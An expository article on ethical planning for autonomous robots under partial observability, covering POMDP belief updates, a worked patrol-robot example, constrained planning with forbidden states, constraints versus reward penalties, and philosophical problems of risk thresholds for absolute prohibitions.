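# Ethical constraints in partially observable planning for autonomous robots

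## How a robot plans when it cannot see the whole situation

Machine ethics studies how to make the behaviour of robots and software morally acceptable. Researchers in the field often treat the facts of a case as known, for example that a patient has refused a medicine or a soldier is surrendering, and ask only what the machine should do. A robot in a care home or on a campus seldom has such certainty. It must choose one action after another using camera images, sound and a map, all of which are somewhat unreliable. Ethical planning under partial observability combines the mathematics of planning with imperfect sensors, which dates from the 1960s, and a much newer effort to write duties, prohibitions and standards of character in a form that a planning program can check. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), on agents that may refuse or reinterpret orders for moral reasons, still describes moral reasoning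 in agents with incomplete knowledge of their domain as an open challenge.

### When the robot can see the state

The basic model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

- a set S of states that the world can be in;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
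- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward to expect from action a in state s. A penalty is a negative reward.

The "Markov" assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The best achievable value V* satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

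V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted expected value of the next state. An optimal policy chooses an action that maximizes this sum in every state. In an MDP, the effects of actions may be uncertain (a wheel slips, a door sticks), but the agent always knows the current state exactly.

### When it cannot

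A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that last assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) traces the framework to Åström's 1965 work on control under uncertainty, which AI researchers later adopted. A POMDP keeps the four parts of the MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o but never s′ itself. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys applications from navigation and driving to grasping and human-robot interaction. It gives the example of a car at a junction without signals, which may do best to slow down at first so that it has time to find out what the pedestrians and other drivers intend.

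The robot cannot use an MDP policy here, because such a policy takes the state as input and the robot does not know the state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) builds this limit into its definition of a POMDP, which allows only observation-based strategies. These cannot treat two situations differently if they look the same to the robot. The robot could react only to its latest observation, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in an office building it would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, and would ignore all its earlier observations.

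Their remedy is memory in a compact form. The robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely and less to the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that the full record of past actions and observations holds no further information about the present state. The policy can therefore take the belief as its input in place of the state, which turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, which is one reason POMDPs are much harder to solve than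 ordinary MDPs.

### The person on the bench

Suppose a robot patrolling a campus at night finds a person lying on a bench. The person either needs help or is resting. Before any sensor reading, the probability that the person needs help is 0.1. The robot's sensor reports distress with probability 0.8 if the person needs help and with probability 0.1 if the person is resting. The robot can pass by, approach, or look again. The penalty is 10 for passing someone who needs help and 2 for disturbing someone who is resting. There is no penalty for approaching someone who needs help or passing someone who is resting. The numbers are invented, but many real decisions in patrol and care have this structure.

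Looking does not change the person's condition, so the transition part of the update drops out. After one report of distress, the belief that the person needs help is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

A second distress report raises the belief to 0.88, by the same formula with 0.47 in place of 0.1. If the first report is "no distress", the belief falls from 0.1 to 0.02 / 0.83, or about 0.024.

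If b is the robot's belief, as a probability, that the person needs help, then passing has an expected penalty of 10b and approaching has an expected penalty of 2(1 − b). These are equal at b = 1/6, about 0.167, so the robot does better to approach when b is higher than that and to pass when it is lower.

| Reports so far | Belief in need | Expected penalty of passing | Expected penalty of approaching |
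|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| No distress | 0.024 | 0.24 | 1.95 |
| Distress | 0.47 | 4.71 | 1.06 |
| Distress, then no distress | 0.165 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| Distress twice | 0.88 | 8.77 | 0.25 |

After a single distress report, the person is still more likely to be resting than not. A robot that treated the most probable state as certain would walk on, and the expected penalty for walking on is more than four times the expected penalty for approaching. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent choosing an action has to consider how uncertain it is, as well as its best guess about the state. In the bench example, the robot also has to weigh the stakes as much as the odds.

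If the robot must act at once, its best choice is to pass, with an expected penalty of 1.0. If it takes one sensor reading first and then chooses the better action, the expected penalty falls to 0.38, of which 0.20 comes from people in need whom the sensor misses and 0.18 from sleepers whom it wrongly flags. POMDP planning needs no special mechanism to account for this benefit, because taking a reading is an action like any other, and its value comes from the better choices that follow.

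The value of a further look can be surprisingly lumpy, though. Take the robot after one distress report, with an expected penalty of 1.06 for approaching. One more look brings that down only to 1.05, because a contrary reading would leave the belief at 0.165, a hair below the threshold, where passing and approaching are about equally bad. Two more looks bring it down to 0.39. A planner that considered one look at a time would see almost no reason to bother, and if looking cost even 0.02 it would stop. One that planned two looks ahead would carry on. (The example puts no penalty on looking, so some limit on the number of looks has to end the process.)

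In the tiger problem, a standard textbook case that Kaelbling and colleagues work through, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, so listening is far better. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead grows to five. An agent with a worse sensor should still act well, but it needs to listen for longer before opening a door.

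All of this depends on the model being correct. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent whose reward is computed from beliefs cannot do well merely by believing that it is in a good state, because the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, provided that the transition and observation models are correct. That condition is hard to meet on a dark campus. If the sensor flags half of all sleepers at night, instead of the one in ten that the model assumes, the correct belief after a distress report is 0.15 and the robot should pass by. The robot still computes 0.47 and wakes the sleeper. Repeated looks can also mislead, because the update treats each report as fresh evidence, while two images taken from the same angle in the same bad light may well contain the same error. Two distress reports would then not justify the computed belief of 0.88.

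### Rules about facts that the robot does not have

People usually state moral rules in terms of the facts of a situation, such as "help anyone who needs it" or "don't disturb anyone who is asleep". In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) defend this approach. They hold that norms and laws determine what an agent ought to do in a given state of the world, regardless of what the agent knows. They therefore model a moral principle as a function that takes the true state and returns the permissible actions, and they propose filtering the robot's options through such principles before it optimises.

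Baum and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hospital robot that receives calls from three patients and can either answer a call or recharge. Its filter requires it to answer if the task behind the call has high priority, and to recharge if the priority is low and the battery would not last for the task and the trip back to the charger. But the designers deliberately withhold the priority from the robot, because patients who could declare their own urgency would be tempted to call everything urgent. The robot has only probabilities for what a call might mean, so the filter lacks the input it needs. Baum and colleagues accept that a robot with incomplete information will sometimes act in a morally suboptimal way, and that its designers must be prepared for this.

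In the bench example, either report can occur in either state, so both states remain possible after any finite series of reports. Whether the robot passes or approaches, it therefore breaks the rule with some probability. A robot that saw the true state would incur no penalty, while the best robot with one reading incurs an average penalty of 0.38. Designers can narrow that gap with more readings or a better sensor, but not with a better ethical theory.

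One response is to restate the rule in terms of beliefs. Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, do this for users' preferences, which people also tend to define over the full state. In their example, a robot on a spaceship has lost communication with the ship, and either of the two may be broken. The user's instruction is to repair the robot if it is "highly" likely to be broken, and otherwise to repair the ship if that is highly likely to be broken. Each "highly" becomes a threshold on the belief, and the planner picks the thresholds that restore communication soonest. The thresholds can take infinitely many values, but they prove that over a limited number of steps these values produce only finitely many different behaviors. In the bench example, the belief after one report is either 0.024 or 0.47, so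 every threshold between those two numbers produces the same behavior.

It would be odd to set the threshold for a moral rule to suit the planner. In the bench example, the threshold of 1/6 comes from the penalties, which are a moral judgement. If the penalty for passing someone in need rises from 10 to 20, the threshold drops to 1/11, which is below the prior of 0.1. The robot should then approach everyone lying on a bench unless a reading gives it reason not to.

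*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* shows how a robot with a sound ethical rule can still break it when its beliefs about the situation are incomplete or false. Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. With one rule, the ethical reasoning is trivially perfect, so any wrongdoing must come from its inputs. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But when it is ordered to drive straight ahead into the same tower, it obeys, because nobody has programmed it to infer that driving forward will topple the tower. After the programmers fix that, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot knocks it down. A version that trusts its own sensors is deceived when the operator says the owner has given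 the tower away. A version that stops believing anyone who has ordered a forbidden act resists every trick, but it is useless to an honest user who has forgotten which tower is which.

A POMDP can represent some of these problems. Its transition function can include the link from driving ahead to a fallen tower, and its observation function can account for a misread colour. Even the operator's word could be treated as an observation with its own error rate, as could a passer-by's "he's only asleep" at the bench. Deception fits less well, because a liar picks the falsehood that works rather than erring at a fixed rate. Briggs concludes that the robot would also need to infer what people believe and intend. His argument that a sound ethical reasoner still acts wrongly when given wrong perceptions therefore also applies to probabilistic planning, where a robot with a wrong observation model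 carries that error into every situation.

### The theories that engineers have encoded

Minimising the expected penalty is itself a moral stance. It treats five disturbed sleepers as exactly as bad as one abandoned person in need, and it lets enough of the one outweigh the other. That is close in spirit to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Other theories reject such exchanges or limit them. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, who keep the ethical requirement separate from the robot's task, encode three:

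- Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong according to whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. In a planner it becomes a list of states that the robot must never enter.
- The theory of prima facie duties, which the philosopher W. D. Ross set out in 1930, recognises several basic duties that can conflict. Each binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the situation.
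- Virtue ethics judges an action by whether a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in similar circumstances.

These are engineers' simplifications, which Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge may miss nuances of the original theories. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the theories that programmers had tried and found no consensus on which theory suits which domain, or on which technique best implements a given theory. He also notes that when a robot learns its conduct through a POMDP, the designer has to make sure that the right behaviour can be derived from what the robot can observe.

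## Ethics as a constraint on the plan, kept apart from the task

A patrol robot has a job that takes time and battery power, and it also has to look out for people. In 2021 Svegliato and colleagues proposed writing the moral requirement as a separate condition that the whole plan must meet, rather than adding moral penalties to the reward that the robot already maximises. They called the result an ethically compliant autonomous system. Their definition allows for a POMDP, but they worked out the details for an MDP, which assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant to its decisions.

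### The parts of the system

An ethically compliant autonomous system has three parts:

- a decision-making model D, such as an MDP, which describes the task and contains nothing moral;
- an ethical context E, which holds the information needed for a moral judgement, such as a list of forbidden states;
- a moral principle ρ, a function that takes a policy and classes it as moral or immoral, given the context.

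The planner looks for the policy π with the highest task value among those that the principle accepts:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π) being true

Because the principle applies to whole policies, the planner can avoid a problem several steps before it arises. An ethical governor checks each action as it comes up, so it could let a robot turn into a lane from which every exit is objectionable.

The requirement may cost the robot something. Let V* be the value of the best policy without the principle and Vρ the value of the best policy with it. The price of morality is the largest gap between them in any state:

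ψ = maxₛ | Vρ(s) − V*(s) |

The ethical constraint does not reduce the value the robot can achieve if the best unrestricted policy is already moral. The system is realizable if at least one policy satisfies the principle. If none does, the designers have to rethink the requirement or the model.

*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020), a short precursor, shows the idea on a robot crossing a simulated library. The robot's duties are to stay quiet and to keep out of people's personal space. The best moral policy takes a longer path and does worse on the task by 12.7, or 15.2 per cent.

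### A plan as a table of visits

To find the best moral policy, Svegliato and colleagues use a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under conditions that are also weighted sums. Alan Manne applied the technique to MDPs in 1960. The unknowns are occupancy measures: μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later times counted at a discount. If the discount factor is 0.9, a robot that repeated one action in one state for ever would have an occupancy there of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The program is

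maximise Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a,

where d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation is bookkeeping: the robot can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which the policy takes action a in that state.

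The moral principle then becomes one more condition on μ. Svegliato and colleagues argue that any principle about policies can take this form, which is plausible because the occupancies determine what the robot does in every state it reaches. If the condition is linear, ordinary solvers can handle the program. Svegliato and colleagues suggest nonlinear conditions for utilitarianism and Kantianism, but leave those theories to later work.

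Discounting has the morally odd side effect of making later violations count less. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps from now uses about a third as much of an allowance as a violation now. This makes no difference for an absolute prohibition, because the allowance is zero.

### Forbidden states

The simplest framework is the one based on divine command theory. Its ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and its principle accepts a policy only if no action that the policy selects has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. In the linear program this becomes

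T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f

If an action might lead to a forbidden state, its transition probability is above zero, so its occupancy must be zero.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the patrol robot has to get from the gate to the library. A narrow passage past the benches takes 4 minutes and has a 0.1 chance of waking someone. The path round the pond takes 7 minutes and disturbs nobody. Without a moral principle, the robot takes the passage. If "someone woken" is a forbidden state, the robot must go round the pond, because the passage has a transition probability of 0.1 into that state. The price of morality is then 3 minutes. If workmen close the pond path, the system is unrealizable, unless staying at the gate counts as an option. A planner with a moral penalty in its reward would instead send the robot through the passage without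 warning, however large the penalty.

Under this rule, even a one-in-a-million chance of waking someone closes the passage, just as a one-in-ten chance would. The program is looser than the principle it came from in another respect, because it constrains only the states that the robot expects to visit, while the principle covers every state. If a passer-by pushes the robot into a state that the plan gave zero probability of reaching, the occupancies there are all zero and the solution contains no instruction for what to do.

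### What the requirement cost a simulated car

Svegliato and colleagues tested three frameworks on a self-driving car crossing a simulated city on three routes. On each road the car finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it, or 10 miles per hour above it. The reward depends only on time.

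In the forbidden-states framework, the "hazardous" setting rules out driving above the speed limit, and the stricter setting also rules out driving at the speed limit in heavy traffic. The duties framework penalizes neglecting smooth or careful driving and limits the expected total penalty. The virtue framework requires the car to act as exemplary drivers did. The losses in value below are percentages of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

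| Framework | Setting | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
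| Virtue | Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The stricter forbidden-states setting and the cautious exemplars reduce task performance by the same amount on all three routes. This makes sense because a cautious exemplar drives at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, and these are the fastest speeds the forbidden states allow. The two settings therefore produce the same speeds, even though philosophers regard the theories behind them as rivals.

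The proactive exemplars also avoid highways and the areas around the school and the college, which nearly doubles the cost of the second route. (Read literally, the virtue framework permits whatever any exemplar did, so adding exemplars could only lower the price. The rise implies that the experiment applied both standards together.)

These simulations show that the solver behaves as the mathematics predicts, with stricter settings reducing task performance more than looser ones. They can't show whether the settings are right. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a compliant system is only as good as its decision model, framework and context.

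### Limits, weights and exchange rates

Svegliato and colleagues gave two reasons not to add a large penalty for bad behaviour to the reward. Small changes to a reward can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour. A reward that covers both the task and the ethics also has to convert one into the other, although the two may have no common unit.

The route to the library shows what is right in the first objection. Suppose the designers allow an average of 0.04 woken sleepers per trip, instead of none. The linear program then sends the robot through the passage on 40 per cent of trips and round the pond on the rest, for an average of 5.8 minutes. Now suppose they replace the limit with a penalty of w minutes for each person woken. The passage then counts as 4 + 0.1w minutes and the pond path as 7, so the two are equal at w = 30. The robot always takes the passage when w is below 30,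 waking an average of 0.1 people per trip, and always takes the pond path when w is above 30. At exactly 30 every mixture of the two is equally good, including the passage every time, so no value of w guarantees an average of 0.04.

This is a general feature of rewards. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, point out that every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy without randomness, while an MDP with a constraint may need a random one. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example close to a patrol, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. No fixed weighting of rewards for the three regions ensures that the agent learns to divide its time this way. With equal weights, for instance, it has no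 reason to prefer the required division to any other.

A robot that follows the random policy, tossing a weighted coin each night to decide whether to risk waking someone, meets the limit, but its operator might be uncomfortable explaining the policy to a person the robot woke.

The case for rewards is much better for absolute prohibitions. In the library example, any w above 30 gives the same plan as the forbidden state. More generally, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that if a finite model contains a policy that is fully ethical by their definition, some finite weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy ethical. They also give an algorithm that finds the smallest such weight.

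Their example is a grid world in which an agent finds rubbish in its way. With an ethical weight below 0.52, the best policy is to throw the rubbish aside, regardless of whether it hits the other agent. Between 0.52 and 0.7, the agent avoids hitting anyone, and above 0.7 it carries the rubbish to a bin. Small changes in the weight can therefore change behaviour abruptly, as Svegliato and colleagues feared, but in a small known model a designer can calculate where these changes occur.

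How large the penalty must be depends on the rest of the model. In the library example, the threshold is the time saved divided by the risk, 3 / 0.1, or 30. If the risk in the passage were 0.001, the threshold would be 3,000, and with a penalty of 100 the robot would take the passage every time. Designers of agents that learn by trial and error can't avoid this problem just by choosing a huge penalty, because *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can make learning noisier and the agent too conservative. Sometimes the size of the penalty hardly matters. In the larger experiments in *MC-CPO* (2026), on tutoring software that might sacrifice learning to keep pupils engaged, a hundredfold change in the penalty made no difference.

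The second objection, about units, is weaker than it looks. A constraint also needs numbers, and the linear program implies an exchange rate between time and people woken, whether or not the designers want one. Loosening the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 people woken per trip lets the robot use the passage on half its trips and cuts the average time from 5.8 to 5.5 minutes. That is 0.3 minutes for 0.01 people, or 30 minutes per person woken. This rate is called the dual price of the limit. A designer who thinks 30 minutes is far too high or too low has a reason to reconsider the 0.04.

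The driving results contain such rates too. Each extra unit of tolerance lowers the price of morality by about 1.4 percentage points on the first route and by 0.8 to 1.0 on the third. The car gives up different amounts on the two routes to respect the same tolerance.

The limit and the penalty therefore differ in what stays fixed when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks lengthen the pond path from 7 minutes to 8. Under the limit, the robot still wakes 0.04 people per trip, and the implied rate rises to 40 minutes per person. Under a fixed penalty of 35 minutes, the robot switches from the pond to the passage and wakes 0.1 people per trip instead of none. Someone who thinks sleep should be weighed against delay may find the switch reasonable, but someone who thinks the sleepers have a claim on the robot will not, since nothing about the sleepers has changed.

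Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction for machine learning generally, with penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Their most persuasive argument is that constraints improve accountability. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits, so outsiders can check it, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but looks like routine tuning. This argument fits a proposal by Svegliato and colleagues that makers publish their systems' moral requirements in the user manual, including gaps, such as a car that considers pedestrians but not wildlife.

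A yes-or-no principle cannot distinguish good deeds from duties. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, observe that some actions are good without being obligatory, and they reward the agent for these alongside penalties for breaking norms. In the rubbish example, a rule against hitting the other agent would leave the rubbish on the ground. The designers could require the agent to put the rubbish in the bin, but the rule would then treat a good deed as a duty.

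### Seven experts write the same rule twice

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether developers find constraints easier to use. They recruited seven planning and robotics experts who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert had to make the simulated car obey the same rule twice, in random order, once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the ethical context of the duties framework. Under this rule, the car could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. It could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation.

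With the duties framework, all seven produced an optimal policy with exactly one expected violation, taking 24 minutes on average. Changing the reward took 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting policies failed. Some were faster than the rule allowed and had more than one expected violation, while others had fewer than one and were needlessly slow.

The difference is large but uncertain. With seven people, one slow participant can move a mean by several minutes, and the two task orders can't be balanced. The researchers were also testing their own method with their own software. More importantly, "at most once in expectation" is a limit on an expected count, which can be written almost word for word as a tolerance in the duties framework but often can't be expressed exactly in a reward function. A flat ban on speeding would have been a fairer comparison, and the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto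 and colleagues suggests that the reward group might then have done well. The study does support the narrower claim that when the requirement is a limit, people do better if they can write down the limit.

The seven successful policies also used their whole allowance. An optimiser will usually do this if violations save time, but it leaves no margin, so the same policy may well exceed the allowance if traffic is heavier than the model assumes.

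### Later tests with learning agents

The newer comparisons use agents that learn by trial and error and have no model from which to build a linear program. A common constrained method, the Lagrangian, raises the penalty weight while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under the limit. In effect, it searches for the constraint's dual variable as the agent learns.

One result clearly favours subtracting moral cost from the reward over treating it as a constraint. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley or push someone into its path, and scores agents by how well they follow a ranked list of moral norms. An agent with the moral cost subtracted from its reward scored highest in all 14 reported combinations of scenario and norms. In the standard switch case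 it scored 0.935, against 0.890 for an agent trained with constrained policy optimisation and 0.024 for the Lagrangian agent.

The Lagrangian agent, though, scored below an agent acting at random in 13 of the 14, which looks more like failed training than evidence against constraints. Moskovitz and colleagues describe one way training can fail, in which the weight and the policy oscillate and a simulated walker with a height limit ends training either walking normally or lying on the ground. The scores of Rosen and colleagues also leave out success at the task. Training doesn't push a constrained agent to improve its moral record once it is within its limit, so a purely moral score puts it at a disadvantage. Even so, a designer who has to train an agent today should take the result seriously, because a well-chosen penalty that trains reliably is better than a constraint that doesn't.

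Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, found that the choice of method made little difference to average results. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy source of food. An unconstrained agent killed at least one harmless animal in 95 per cent of episodes. Fixed penalties, a range of weights, a Lagrangian limit and a fourth method that judges each episode separately all reached about the same trade-off between score and average violations. Every method that achieved near-total compliance lowered the score by about 16 per cent. This loss is in effect a price of morality, and it seems to result from the requirement and the world rather than from how the designers wrote the requirement down.

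The methods did differ in how they spread violations across episodes. With a budget of one killing per episode, the per-episode method exceeded the budget in 0.4 per cent of episodes and the Lagrangian method in 1.3 per cent, with nearly equal scores. The closest weighted agent exceeded it in 13.8 per cent, but its average violation rate was also nearly twice as high, so the comparison is less clear-cut than Singh and colleagues suggest. On a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut, the per-episode method had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes and the Lagrangian method in 55 per cent. These results come from one game with three training runs per setting, and one run on the wood task collapsed.

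The gap arises because a limit on an expected count, like the 0.04 in the library example, allows a bad night if enough quiet nights offset it, even though the quiet nights do nothing for the person woken on the bad one. A planner with a model can close this gap by adding the night's count to the state and forbidding any state in which the count has reached two. Once the robot has woken one person, using the passage risks reaching a forbidden state, so the robot goes round the pond for the rest of the night.

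## What it means to break a prohibition when the facts are uncertain

A rule against forbidden states is easy to apply when the robot knows which state it is in and has some actions that cannot lead to a violation. Neither condition holds in the bench example. The robot must not leave someone who needs help or disturb someone who is resting, but it has only a belief about whether the person needs help or is resting, so either passing or approaching could break a prohibition. Its designers therefore have to decide how likely or how harmful a violation must be before the prohibition rules an action out.

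### Three readings of a prohibition

Let v(s, a) be 1 if action a breaks the prohibition in state s, and 0 if it does not. The risk of an action under belief b is then

r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) v(s, a)

Designers can read the prohibition in three ways:

- Zero risk: the robot may take action a only if r(b, a) = 0.
- Chance constraint: the robot may take action a only if r(b, a) ≤ δ, where δ is a small threshold such as 0.05.
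- Harm limit: the robot may take action a only if Σₛ b(s) c(s, a) ≤ k, where c(s, a) measures how bad the violation would be.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses the first two options as they apply to people. He also discusses a fourth, in which an absolute prohibition applies only when a violation is certain. A robot with a noisy sensor is never certain, so a prohibition of this kind would never stop it from doing anything.

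For a single action, the harm limit is a chance constraint whose threshold depends on the stakes. If every violation does harm c, a limit of k allows a violation probability of up to k/c. Over a whole plan, designers can limit the expected total harm instead, which turns the model into a constrained POMDP. *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems* (Jamgochian, 2024) uses constraints of this kind, for example in a simulated task where the planner must store carbon underground without leaks but cannot see the rock. Guarantees are hard to give in such tasks because the agent may lack the information it needs to meet the requirement.

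Nickles and Rettinger (2009), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*, had earlier proposed either removing every action sequence that leads to a violation or lowering its value. They acknowledge that a lower value makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out. Their simplest case is a ban on an action itself, which avoids uncertainty about whether the robot is breaking the rule. For example, a robot that must never record sound knows whether it is recording. If the rule is never to record anyone who has not agreed, the robot may not know whether a person has agreed.

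Huemer rejects a similar solution for people. An absolutist might forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, on the grounds that people know their own intentions. But someone who intends to harm a particular person can still be unsure whether that person is innocent.

### The readings applied to the bench

Under the zero-risk reading, the robot may neither pass nor approach unless its belief is exactly 0 or 1. More observations never bring the belief to either value, so the robot would stand at the bench indefinitely. A person who needed help would not get it, just as if the robot had passed.

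Under a 5 per cent chance constraint on each prohibition, the robot may pass when its belief that the person needs help is at most 0.05, and may approach when that belief is at least 0.95. The table compares this constraint with a harm limit of 0.5, using the earlier penalties of 10 for leaving someone in need and 2 for disturbing a sleeper.

| Reports so far | Belief in need | Zero risk allows | 5% chance constraint allows | Harm limit of 0.5 allows |
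|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| No distress | 0.024 | Neither | Passing | Passing |
| Distress | 0.47 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Distress twice | 0.88 | Neither | Neither | Approaching |
| Distress three times | 0.98 | Neither | Approaching | Approaching |

The chance constraint is workable. In 83 per cent of encounters, the first report is "no distress" and the robot can move on. It needs three distress reports in a row to approach, or four if one "no distress" report comes in between.

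After two distress reports, the robot is 88 per cent sure that someone needs help, but it must keep looking because the 12 per cent risk of waking a sleeper is too high. The constraint treats disturbing a nap and abandoning a person as equally serious. The harm limit lets the robot approach because it counts abandonment as worse. Designers could get the same result by setting a separate threshold for each prohibition, but choosing those thresholds would require the same judgement about harm.

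Under both rules, the robot may take neither action for some range of beliefs. For chance constraints, this range disappears only if the two thresholds add up to at least 1, which no one who took both prohibitions seriously would accept. A robot that could run out of time or battery therefore needs a fallback for beliefs in that range.

It also matters when the planner measures the risk. Suppose the robot takes a single reading, and the designers require that, over all encounters, the chance of leaving someone in need be at most 5 per cent. Passing after every "no distress" report contributes 2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.2). Passing after every distress report would add another 8 (0.1 × 0.8), so the robot could walk past three in eight of the people its sensor flagged, each with a 47 per cent chance of needing help, and still meet the limit. To protect a person about whom the robot already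 has evidence, the designers have to apply the limit to the robot's belief when it acts.

### Small risks that add up

That limit has its own weakness, which appears when the robot meets many people. Suppose it passes 100 people, each after one report of no distress. Every one of these decisions carries a permitted risk of 2.4 per cent, but the chance that the robot leaves at least one person in need is

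1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

and the expected number of such people is 2.4. If the designers would have rejected a 91 per cent chance for a single decision, it is not obvious why they should accept it for a hundred.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, turned this kind of case into an argument against absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. With a threshold of 5 per cent for illustration, the argument runs as follows:

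1. It is always wrong to kill someone who endangers others unintentionally, but right to kill a deliberate attacker to save lives.
2. When the facts are uncertain, the prohibition applies if the chance that the skier is innocent is above 5 per cent. Below that, the shooter ought to save the ten.
3. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people. Each has a 4.9 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other.
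4. The shooter therefore ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second.
5. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.951², or 9.6 per cent, so the shooter must not shoot both.
6. If it is right to do one thing and right to do another, it is right to do both.

The last three steps contradict one another, and Smith and Jackson attribute the contradiction to the threshold. Without a threshold, an absolutist must forbid either every action that might break the prohibition, which is almost every action, or only those certain to break it, of which there are almost none. Smith and Jackson also imagine a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet, which makes it harder to reply that the two shots should be judged separately.

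Huemer restricts the principle used in step 6 to actions that are each right whether or not the agent performs the other. The restriction excludes cases like his example of a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. The actions in the skier case meet this condition, as do those in the case of a hundred strangers on benches.

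Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves a more general result about rules that judge an action by its own possible outcomes, without comparing it with the alternatives. No such rule can do all four of the following: give a verdict on every action, permit some risks, forbid some actions that are not certain to break the prohibition, and treat morally equivalent actions alike. Lee-Stronach argues that absolutists can avoid this problem by comparing the available options.

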